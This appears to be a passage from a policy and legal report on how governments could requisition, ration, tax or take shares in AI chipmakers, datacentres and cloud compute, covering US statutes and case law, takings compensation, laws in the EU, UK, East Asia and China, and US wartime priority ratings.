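- Under section 3816, an order worth more than $25 million requires notice to the Armed Services Committees and a wait of 60 days while Congress is in session. At an assumed $2 an hour, $25 million rents 100,000 accelerators for about five days. (The section also lets either house block the order. That part is probably invalid since *INS v. Chadha*, in which the Supreme Court rejected one-house vetoes in 1983.)
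- Both statutes let the government run a plant in order to produce something. They fit badly if the aim is to shut down a dangerous system.

Officials who seized a datacentre would have physical access to the disks that hold a model's weights, but that would not give them a right to use the weights, particularly if the weights belonged to a tenant that had not refused any government order.

Section 3816 also contains a production quota. The President can require every US steel producer to set aside an equal percentage of its output for military orders, and can seize the mills of any producer that refuses. This quota resembles a compute quota enforced by seizure, but it applies only to steel. Congress could use it as a model for a law on accelerators.

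**Section 706 of the Communications Act**

Section 706 has different triggers for radio and wire. Under the U.S. Code, a national emergency is enough only for radio. For wire facilities, the President must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. He can then close a facility, remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. These powers end at most six months after the war or threat does. Commentators sometimes conflate the radio and wire triggers. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, describes sweeping presidential powers over communications in wartime or a national emergency.

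The Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental" to sending a signal. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a datacentre answering requests over fibre-optic cable. The definition fits a training run much less well, because the signals may never leave the building. A court would probably limit the power to network equipment.

An order closing the links to a datacentre would end commercial deployment there without the government seizing any accelerators. The section provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it closes one.

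**IEEPA**

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the main legal basis for US economic sanctions. The President can use it only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block, regulate or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Blocking freezes property, but the owner keeps title. Since 2001 the President has also been able to confiscate property and take title to it, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. He can confiscate it only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that he determines took part in the hostilities or attack.

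These powers do not cover an American company's datacentre unless a foreign party has an interest in it. TSMC's plant in Arizona is a more plausible target because TSMC is Taiwanese. The President could restrict the plant's dealings in a suitable emergency, but could not confiscate it unless TSMC had helped to attack the United States.

**Power supply**

Under a separate provision, where the safety of the United States demands it, the government may take possession of a licensed hydropower project, run it for as long as the President thinks necessary and then return it (U.S. Code, 2015). The government must pay compensation for the use. A datacentre that depends on such a project could lose its power.

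### *Youngstown* and seizure without a statute

In an emergency, a President might decide that these statutes are too slow or too narrow and order a seizure anyway, as President Truman did in 1952.

During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a national strike for 9 April. Hours before it began, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

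Justice Black, writing for the court, held that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed such takings, Title II of the DPA (then still in force) and what is now section 3816. In 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

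Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events.
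3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them.

**Example: one datacentre seizure, three legal positions**

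A cyberattack has disabled part of the electricity grid. The Defense Department wants a site with 100,000 accelerators to help with the defence, and the owner refuses to move its customers. The President sends officials to take over the site.

If Congress had passed an act allowing the seizure of datacentres in a cyber emergency, a President who used it would be in Jackson's first category. A court would almost certainly uphold the seizure, and the parties would then argue over how much the government owes.

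Without such an act, a President who relies on section 3816 is still in the first category if a court accepts that computing is an "article" and the government has placed a proper order and waited the 60 days. If the court does not accept that computing is an "article", he has no statute to rely on.

In the last version, the President relies on the Constitution alone. The government argues that the seizure falls in the second category, because Congress has never legislated on the seizure of datacentres. The owner argues that it falls in the third, because Congress has legislated on the seizure of industrial plants, limited it to cases where the owner refuses a military order, and let the general requisition power lapse.

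The owner's argument is probably stronger because it follows Jackson's reasoning in the steel seizure case, but the result is not certain. Justice Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought a President could act in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it. The government would have its best chance with a short seizure during an ongoing attack.

Even if the owner won in court, the ruling might come too late for the site's customers. Nearly eight weeks passed between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's ruling, which was fast for a case of that size. A cloud customer that lost access for eight weeks would probably have moved to another provider, if one had capacity to sell.

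### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. For a permanent taking, this is normally the property's market value at the time. For a temporary taking, it is normally the market rent. Two Supreme Court cases about wartime seizures show when the government must pay more than rent for a temporary taking.

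In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its customers. The court held that the government owed compensation for the lost use of the company's customer base as well as rent for the building and machines. An owner waiting to get a plant back cannot easily take the money and start again elsewhere, as an owner who had lost it permanently could.

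A small cloud company with only one site could make the same claim. A large one could probably move some customers to other datacentres, which would reduce its loss and therefore its claim.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned a mine that the government had held for about five months in 1943 to prevent a strike. The court rejected the government's argument that it had not really taken the mine, and awarded the company $2,241.26 for operating losses caused by a wage increase during that period. Four of the five justices in the majority would have made the government bear all the losses of a business that it seizes and operates. By analogy, a government that ordered a seized datacentre to run at full power through an electricity price spike could owe the extra cost.

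**The cost of 100,000 accelerators**

Renting 100,000 accelerators for a year (8,760 hours) at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives an upper limit for the hourly rate. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of $15 billion a year by the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 gives $5.71 an hour, which is too high because the money also pays for machines at Colossus 2.

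| Length of taking | At an assumed $2 an hour | At the $5.71 upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $0.43 billion | $1.23 billion |
| One year | $1.75 billion | $5.00 billion |

Buying a leading laboratory would cost far more than renting accelerators. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That sum would pay the rent on 100,000 accelerators for about 800 years at $2 an hour, or 280 years at the upper limit. A government that needs computing capacity therefore has a strong financial reason to requisition the use of machines rather than take ownership of the companies.

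Model weights would be harder to price. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer whose weights the government took would probably have a claim. Developers rarely sell frontier model weights, so a court would have few market prices to work from and might have to estimate future revenue. That estimate would depend heavily on how soon a better model was likely to replace the one taken.

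### When a quota could itself be a taking

A quota leaves the owner in possession of the machines, so it is less obvious than with a seizure that the government has taken anything. That probably depends on whether the government uses the reserved machines or only stops others from using them.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is the most helpful case for owners. Under a marketing scheme from the 1930s, raisin growers had to hand over a share of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking for which the government had to pay. A cloud company subject to a 30% compute quota could argue that the quota is a similar taking.

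The comparison is imperfect because the growers lost title to the raisins, while a cloud company would keep its machines and charge for the hours that the state used. The company would have a stronger claim for hours that the state reserved but did not use. In the earlier example of a set-aside that left 18,000 accelerators idle, it would lose $864,000 a day at $2 per accelerator per hour.

*United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is a good precedent for the government if it caps commercial use. In 1942 officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more essential work. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. An order to stop commercial training or limit inference could similarly cost a company a great deal without entitling it to compensation.

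Between these cases, courts weigh the economic effect of a measure, its interference with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A company that built datacentres while the DPA was in force would struggle to argue that it did not expect priority orders. It would have a stronger claim if the government allocated most of its capacity for several years.

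**Customers' claims**

Customers are in a worse position than owners. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's whole output for 1918, and a buyer with a favourable contract never received its steel. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing.

A customer with a right in the property itself may have a stronger claim to compensation. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), a paper mill had the right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara. The government requisitioned the power in the First World War, and the mill lost its water. The court held that the government had taken the mill's right and had to pay for it.

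A developer with an exclusive lease of a whole datacentre might fall within the Niagara case. A business that buys access to a model by subscription looks much more like the steel buyer. The DPA also shields a complying provider from damages claims, so the business would probably bear most of its own loss.

### Shareholding as a separate route

A state can also become an owner by acquiring shares. This requires no emergency and, if the company agrees, no seizure statute. The rights attached to the shares determine what the state can then decide, and those rights differ widely across two recent US holdings and one proposal.

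**Intel: votes that follow the board**

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants Intel had already been awarded, and the rest was tied to Secure Enclave, a programme for making defence chips. Intel operates its own chip factories, so this is a state shareholding in frontier AI infrastructure, or close to it. According to Intel (2025), the holding is passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

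Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, reports that the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, except where that would break the law. The department can vote freely on breaches of the share agreement, anything that would impair Intel's ability to comply with it, and any attempt to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

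The government also received warrants for about 240 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrants discourage Intel from selling the fabs but don't prohibit a sale. None of these rights lets an official choose which customer's wafers go through a fab first, so the government would still need a rated order to do that.

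The government's stake in Intel may have some influence beyond its formal rights. Intel warned investors that the government might become its largest shareholder while also regulating it, and that this could deter other companies from making strategic deals with Intel.

**US Steel: vetoes without a financial stake**

The government obtained its "golden share" in US Steel through a security review of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. In June 2025, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* prohibited the sale unless the companies signed a national security agreement. The agreement provided for a single preferred share that has almost no economic value but gives the government a list of vetoes.

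US Steel needs written consent from President Trump, or someone he designates, to change its name, move its headquarters or reduce its planned investment, according to S&P Global (2025). With some exceptions, it also needs this consent to make material changes in where it buys steel and raw materials in the United States. Moving production or jobs abroad requires consent too, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The company also cannot close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, except for temporary idling and events outside its control.

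The share also carries the right to appoint one director. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the seat and gave the consent powers to an under secretary in the same department.

These vetoes affect daily operations more directly than anything in the Intel agreement. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, then reversed its decision. According to TTNews (2025), the White House said it had threatened to use the golden share. With the same rights over a datacentre company, a President could stop it closing a site or moving work overseas. He could not make it start a particular training run, because a veto only blocks what the company proposes. A future agreement could add workloads to the list, but the government had unusual bargaining power over US Steel because the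 sale needed its approval. It would not have that power over an American AI company with no foreign buyer.

**The Sanders bill: half of the votes**

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a much larger stake in June 2026. His bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in new shares, giving the Treasury 50% of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and every existing shareholder's percentage would halve. Later share issues would trigger a matching tax, so the Treasury's half would not shrink.

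The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI datacentres, AI chips, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would apply along most of the American AI supply chain. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from their AI operations. That separation could disrupt customers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft more than the change in shareholders would.

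A seven-member commission, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60%, which would give the commission a majority.

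The bill grants no power to choose workloads. The commission would have influence through the board, which appoints the managers who decide how to use the machines. Its directors could press to delay a training run on grounds of public safety, and the bill would protect them from claims that they had neglected shareholders' profits. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes using the votes to block harmful decisions and presents the bill as a way for the public to slow AI down.

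Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. A common cap on training, agreed through the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably breach this clause, so the government would still need a separate law for an industry-wide quota.

The bill offers shareholders no compensation for a holding that Sanders's office values at $7 trillion. Shareholders would probably challenge it as a taking. Courts have generally not treated federal taxes as takings, but they do not appear to have considered a tax that collects half of a company's shares.

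Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports his further point that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. The conflict would be sharpest in a shortage, when officials might have to divide compute between companies that pay the state a dividend and smaller ones that do not. This is hypothetical for now, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

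## Emergency powers over chips and datacentres outside the United States

The American emergency powers mostly don't extend abroad, where most of the factories that supply American datacentres are. Governments in Europe and East Asia have their own emergency laws, but these mainly cover goods and factories, so ministers generally have clearer authority over a chip fab than over a datacentre.

### European Union

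**The Chips Act of 2023**

The European Union's Chips Act provides for priority-rated orders much like those under the DPA, but only in a formally declared crisis. Two conditions must both hold:

- serious disruption to the supply of chips, or to trade in them, causes significant shortages
- the shortages keep essential products from critical sectors, with serious effects on how those sectors function.

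The critical sectors include energy, health, defence and digital infrastructure. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, has "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis, it can propose that the Council activate the crisis stage. Approval normally requires the votes of 15 of the 27 national governments in the Council, representing 65% of the EU's population. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

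*When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that a war, export blockade or natural disaster that severely disrupted the dominant maker of leading-edge chips could arguably meet both conditions. A shortage that only made AI companies wait longer for accelerators probably would not.

During a crisis, the Commission can require any company in the chip supply chain to report its production capacity and any disruptions. A company that gives a false or late answer, deliberately or through gross negligence, faces a fine of up to €300,000. The Commission can also buy chips on behalf of member states if at least two governments ask.

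A priority-rated order goes further. The company must accept the order and put it ahead of all its other obligations, at a "fair and reasonable price". The Commission can impose this duty on two groups:

- fabs with a special EU status, which the Commission grants to plants that bring a new kind of production to Europe
- other chip companies that agreed to the duty in return for public money.

Four projects received the special status in October 2025: two in Dresden, one in Austria and one in Sicily. None of them is due to make leading AI accelerators.

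The Commission must hear the company's views before issuing an order. It cannot issue an order that the company lacks the capacity to fill even after delaying other customers' orders, or one that would cause particular hardship, such as a serious threat to the business. The US regulation has no general hardship exception. As in the United States, a company that breaks a contract because it had to comply with an order is not liable to the customer.

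Under the EU Chips Act, only users in critical sectors and their suppliers can benefit from an order, and they must show that their own precautions failed. EU rules on critical infrastructure count cloud and datacentre companies as digital infrastructure, so a datacentre operator could qualify. The Commission could then order chipmakers to supply the operator ahead of a carmaker, but it could not use the Act to decide which jobs ran on those chips.

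**Example: the cost of refusing a European order**

The maximum penalty for refusing a priority-rated order is 1.5% of a company's daily turnover for each working day. A chipmaker with annual sales of €10 billion has a daily turnover of about €27 million, so it would pay up to about €411,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the total would be up to about €103 million, or 1% of its annual sales.

In a severe shortage, a company might earn more than the fine by selling the same chips to someone else. The prison penalty in the US Defense Production Act is harder to treat as a business cost.

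The Council has never activated the crisis stage. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the crisis mechanisms were not ready for use. In a later evaluation, the Commission said it could not yet issue priority-rated orders because the fabs concerned would not operate until 2028 and it had not adopted the practical rules.

**The proposed replacement**

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a regulation to repeal and replace the 2023 Act. It keeps the earlier Act's crisis test, Council vote and 12-month limit, but makes two relevant changes.

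The proposal would extend priority-rated orders beyond fabs. They could also apply to equipment and materials makers, packaging plants and some chip designers, if these companies hold one of two new kinds of EU status. Freshfields expects this extension to be among the most debated parts of the proposal. However, the definition of products that an order can cover lists chips, intermediate products and materials. It does not obviously include chipmaking machines, so ASML's lithography systems may fall outside it.

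The Commission could also demand information before a crisis begins, once it has warning of a serious disruption. Companies that share data through a new industry platform would be exempt from individual requests.

The EU institutions aim to adopt the proposal by the second quarter of 2027. Wider powers would not give the EU much more to allocate. According to the European Commission, the EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. When the Commission proposed the original Act, companies based in the EU accounted for less than 4% of the industry's global capital spending (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission hopes to support a leading-edge plant, but pilot production might not start until 2030–2033.

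**The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act**

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) covers supply crises in goods and services generally. An official EU summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*, lists the availability of critical goods and services among the Act's aims. The Council must activate an emergency mode, and the Act then requires a further step before the Commission can use the strongest measures.

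Those measures include information requests and priority-rated requests. A company can decline a priority-rated request. The Commission's original proposal would have let it compel companies, but governments and the European Parliament removed that power.

The Act probably does not cover accelerators. The proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459* (2022), excluded semiconductors, and the adopted version appears to keep the exclusion. Computing could count as a critical service, but priority-rated requests apply only to goods. The EU therefore has no clear power to impose a compute quota, and a national government that wanted one would have to rely on its own law.

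### The Netherlands

The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets the government intervene in a company in exceptional circumstances, including to protect the supply of critical goods, according to Dataconomy's *What did Nexperia do to trigger a highly exceptional Dutch intervention* (2025). The economic affairs minister does this by issuing an order to the company.

The minister's order to the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025 shows how far the government thinks the power extends. The order let him block or reverse decisions that could harm the company or Europe's supply of its chips, while normal production continued. This resembles the US government's vetoes over US Steel, except that Nexperia had not agreed to it. The managers still decided which chips to make and who received them, so the order counts as friction under the tests used here.

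The Act would probably also support an order to keep chips available for essential users, since that is its stated purpose. It would be a poor basis for an order about AI workloads, because computing is a service rather than a good. A separate Dutch law from 1962 covers the requisition of property and provides for compensation.

The Netherlands has more influence over AI chips through ASML than through its own fabs. The government already decides through export licences where ASML may send its most advanced machines, so it would have little need for the 1952 Act, though a minister could argue under the Act that a lithography machine is a critical good and must stay in the country.

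### United Kingdom

**The Civil Contingencies Act 2004**

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets UK ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. They can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, "with or without compensation". The regulations could cover a fab, a datacentre or a cloud service, and could order a company to run a state job or to suspend commercial inference.

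The Act can be used only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the security of the country. For human welfare, it gives a closed list of harms, which includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. A chip shortage is not on the list, so it would count only if it caused one of those harms. A cyberattack on the electricity grid would qualify much more easily.

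The need must also be urgent, and each measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights law, so confiscation without payment would be hard to defend.

No government has used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. When ministers wanted to keep British Steel's furnaces running in April 2025, Parliament passed a new act in a day instead. A future government might well seek similar legislation for datacentres.

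**The National Security and Investment Act 2021**

The National Security and Investment Act applies when someone acquires control of a company or an asset. A minister who finds a risk to national security can block the deal, attach conditions to it or order the buyer to sell. The minister can also appoint someone to run or supervise the business. In 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a chip plant in Newport, Wales.

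The Act covers rights to use an asset as well as ownership of it. A foreign developer's long lease of a whole British datacentre could therefore give ministers a reason to intervene, and they could set conditions on who uses the machines. The Act gives ministers no power without an acquisition, however serious the emergency, so they could not use it to make an established British cloud provider prioritise a ministry's computing work.

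### Taiwan

Taiwan's law matters to every buyer of advanced chips because TSMC has plants on the island. An order from the Taiwanese government could delay new chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon at the same time.

Taiwan's main statute on emergency powers of this kind is the All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001. In peacetime, it requires agencies to plan for mobilisation and keep records of the materials and facilities they might need. In a war or comparable emergency, the government can requisition materials and facilities but must pay compensation.

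The constitution gives the president a broader power. With the cabinet's approval, the president can issue an emergency decree and take "all necessary measures" against an imminent danger or a serious economic crisis. The president must submit the decree to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if the legislature rejects it. After the 1999 earthquake, President Lee Teng-hui issued a decree that allowed officials to requisition vacant land, vehicles and equipment. No Taiwanese government is known to have requisitioned a chip fab.

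Taiwan's armed forces would probably need only a small share of TSMC's output, and much of what they needed would be older types of chip. Foreign buyers could lose more supply if engineers were called up as reservists, or if the government reserved electricity for other uses. The government could also restrict exports. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days.

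Foreign customers could do little about any of these measures, because TSMC could probably cite the government's order as a defence against claims for late delivery.

Existing datacentres would keep working. At the growth rate of 2025, a year without new deliveries would leave the world with about a third of the compute it would otherwise have. Customers would first see delayed expansion and higher prices rather than a loss of service.

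### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's most relevant law for a peacetime chip shortage is the Price Stabilization Act. When a shortage or a sharp price rise threatens the economy, the government can direct the production, shipment and export of a product for up to five months. In early 2020 it required face-mask makers to sell half of their output through public channels, then raised the share to 80%.

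The same power could apply to high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. If the South Korean government reserved 30% of their output for domestic users, accelerator makers elsewhere would have to compete for the rest. This memory is already scarce, so they would probably make fewer accelerators.

Two further powers apply in more serious emergencies. The Requisition Act lets the military take goods, land and facilities in wartime, in return for compensation. Article 76 of the constitution lets the president issue emergency economic orders if there is no time to convene the National Assembly, which must then approve them. Both powers are broad enough to cover a fab or a datacentre, although neither mentions AI.

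Japan relies more on subsidies. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministers designate critical products and pay companies to secure their supply. The designated products include semiconductors and cloud programs, and the government has used the scheme to help pay for AI accelerators at Japanese cloud companies. Under a related law, the subsidy for TSMC's plant in Kumamoto came with a commitment to produce for at least ten years and to increase output when chips are scarce. The company accepts these duties in return for the subsidy, so they are closer to contract terms than to a requisition.

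An older Japanese law, the Act on Emergency Measures for Stabilizing Living Conditions of the Public, would also allow a quota. Passed during the 1973 oil crisis, it lets the cabinet allocate or ration goods that are important to the economy if prices are rising sharply, or likely to, and the shortage is severe and hard to correct. Like the South Korean law, it covers goods, so it would apply more readily to accelerators awaiting sale than to rented computing time. The Self-Defense Forces Act also allows officials to take goods from producers and traders, with compensation, if the government orders the armed forces to defend the country.

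### China

**The National Defence Mobilisation Law**

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies when the state orders full or partial mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to mobilise. If the threat is immediate, the government and the military leadership can act first and report afterwards.

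If state reserves are not enough, officials can requisition civilian equipment, premises and materials. Every organisation must accept requisition, though a few things, such as household necessities, are exempt. The state must return what it can after use and compensate owners for losses. The law also allows special controls on information networks, energy and communications, so it could cover datacentres and the cloud services that run on them. It makes no exception for foreign owners such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have fabs in China.

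**Published policy in peacetime**

China has influenced where companies build datacentres without needing this law. In February 2022 the government approved a plan for eight national computing hubs and ten datacentre clusters, intended to move computing work from the crowded east to western regions with more energy. In December 2023 it set a target for the hubs to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. The plan influences location and investment, but datacentre owners still choose which customers to serve and which computing jobs to run.

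The Chinese state also owns part of the industry. It controls the three main telecoms companies, which run large cloud businesses, and state funds hold shares in SMIC, the country's leading foundry. The third phase of the national chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan. A state investor holds 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. These holdings are not evidence that officials select individual AI jobs, but the government could probably obtain compute from a state-owned telecoms company without a formal emergency order.

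**Press reports about foreign chips**

China's instructions on foreign accelerators are harder to establish from the public record. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, but the summons itself did not ban the chip.

The stronger claims come from journalists citing unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded datacentres early in construction to remove foreign AI chips. The Chinese government has not published either instruction, so their legal basis and the penalties for ignoring them are unknown. If the reports are right, the state was controlling which chips companies could buy. That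 reduces the compute available to their customers but does not determine what the remaining machines run.

### The powers compared

The table gives the strongest order each law appears to allow. Where a law does not mention chips or computing, the entry under "object" is a judgement about how its general terms would apply.

| Law | Trigger | Object | Strongest permitted order | Compensation | Known uses |
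|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act | Crisis stage activated by the Council | Chips from certain fabs | Fill a priority-rated order first | Fair and reasonable price | None |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Emergency mode and a further step | Goods other than chips | A priority request that the company can decline | Payment for the goods | None known |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Exceptional circumstances | Fab, chips | Block or reverse company decisions; probably keep goods available | No payment known | Nexperia, 2025 |
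| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Urgent emergency threatening serious damage | Fab, chips, datacentre, cloud service | Requisition or confiscate | With or without | None |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Acquisition that creates a security risk | Fab, datacentre, AI company | Forced sale or appointed manager | Sale price, paid by the buyer | Newport chip plant, 2022 |
| Taiwan's mobilisation law | War or comparable emergency | Fab, chips, datacentre | Requisition | Yes | None known for fabs |
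| South Korea's Price Stabilization Act | Shortage or sharp price rise | Chips | Direct production and shipments for up to five months | Payment for goods sold | Face masks, 2020; none known for chips |
| South Korea's Requisition Act | War or comparable emergency | Fab, chips, datacentre | Requisition | Yes | None known for chips |
| Japan's 1973 emergency law | Severe shortage and rising prices | Chips | Allocation or rationing | No general right known | Face masks, 2020; none known for chips |
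| China's mobilisation law | Full or partial mobilisation | Fab, chips, datacentre, cloud service | Requisition | Yes, for losses | None known for AI infrastructure |

The British and Chinese laws give governments the clearest authority over cloud services. But the United Kingdom has few frontier datacentres and China has only a small share of the world's AI compute, so most of the compute that serves paying customers worldwide is outside both governments' reach.

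### The territorial limit

A state can pass laws about what its companies do abroad, but it normally cannot enforce them on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The US government can therefore punish an American cloud company at home for what it does in Ireland, but it cannot send officials into the company's Dublin datacentre. The Irish government can do that, but it cannot give orders to the parent company's engineers in Seattle.

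This also limits what a state gains by taking over a fab. The order covers the building, machines and stock, but it does not oblige ASML to send spare parts or an American supplier to renew a software licence. Those companies' own governments can forbid them to help. The United States also applies its export controls to some foreign products made with American technology, which is how it cut Huawei off from TSMC in Taiwan.

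A country that hosts a company's other plants can also retaliate. After the Dutch order on Nexperia, China restricted exports from the company's Chinese operations. The Dutch minister had power over decisions at headquarters but could not order the Chinese plant to ship. *When the chips are down*, a commentary from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, describes the company and the Dutch government trying to calm the situation by promising that talks would secure exemptions.

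Under the EU's Chips Act, a chip company in the EU that receives another country's priority order must inform the European Commission or face a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign order significantly affects critical sectors during a crisis, the Commission can require the company to accept European orders too, even if it has no special EU status. The Act does not specify which order the company should fill first if it cannot fill both.

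**Example: one datacentre, two governments**

For example, an American cloud company might have a site with 50,000 accelerators in a European country. During a cyberattack, the host government could pass an emergency law and reserve 20,000 of them to protect hospitals and the electricity grid. The company's European customers would then share the remaining 30,000.

If the US government objects and forbids the parent company from providing software updates or access to American models at the site, the host government can still occupy the building and fine the local subsidiary. But it cannot make staff in the United States maintain the scheduler, and it may not have a usable copy of the models its ministries wanted to run.

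The parent company then has to break one government's order or the other's. If it follows the American order, customers using the other 30,000 accelerators could also lose their service, although the host government never asked for those machines. A business that depends on the site would therefore need to know who supplies the site's software and models, as well as which country the site is in.

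## Evidence from history: wartime allocation and plant seizures in the United States

Governments have hardly ever used the powers described so far on chips or datacentres. The fullest record of similar powers in practice comes from American industry between 1917 and 1953, when the federal government ranked orders by priority, rationed metals, stopped car production, and took over railways, coal mines and a mail-order company. It changed its rationing methods several times, mostly because the simpler ones had failed.

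### Why priority ratings stopped working

The United States began giving priority ratings to military orders in the summer of 1940. Suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first, as they do under today's DPA. The original ratings were A, B and C, each with ten steps. *Defensive War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of the war, describes how officials added finer steps within A-1, and later added AA and AAA ratings, as top-rated orders began to compete with each other.

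The rules encouraged this. A contractor with an A rating could apply it to any material he thought he needed, and the rating had no expiry date. Officials also had a motive to be generous. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) points out that an official who gave every contract the top rating could avoid blame if one ran late.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, military buyers had almost unlimited money. In the first six months of 1942 they placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in any previous year. According to Time magazine, the War Production Board, the new agency in charge of industry, and the military's munitions board announced that year that essential uses of steel came to 117% of the country's maximum capacity.

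Officials issued more top-rated claims than the supply of steel could meet. Because of this rating inflation, a high rating no longer secured delivery. It became what *Defensive War* calls a "hunting license", which gave a contractor the right to look for steel but no assurance of finding any.

The effects went well beyond late deliveries. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft manufacturers. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more. In the summer and autumn of 1942, dozens and possibly hundreds of production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

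**Example: 150 units of top-rated orders for 100 units of steel**

A group of mills can deliver 100 units of steel this quarter. A shipyard orders 60 units, a tank factory 50 and an aircraft factory 40, all with the top rating. A farm machinery maker orders 20 with a lower rating. The mills fill equally rated orders by date of receipt. The shipyard ordered first, followed by the tank factory.

| User | Ordered | Received under ratings | Received under allotments |
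|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Tank factory | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Aircraft factory | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Farm machinery maker | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 100 | 100 |

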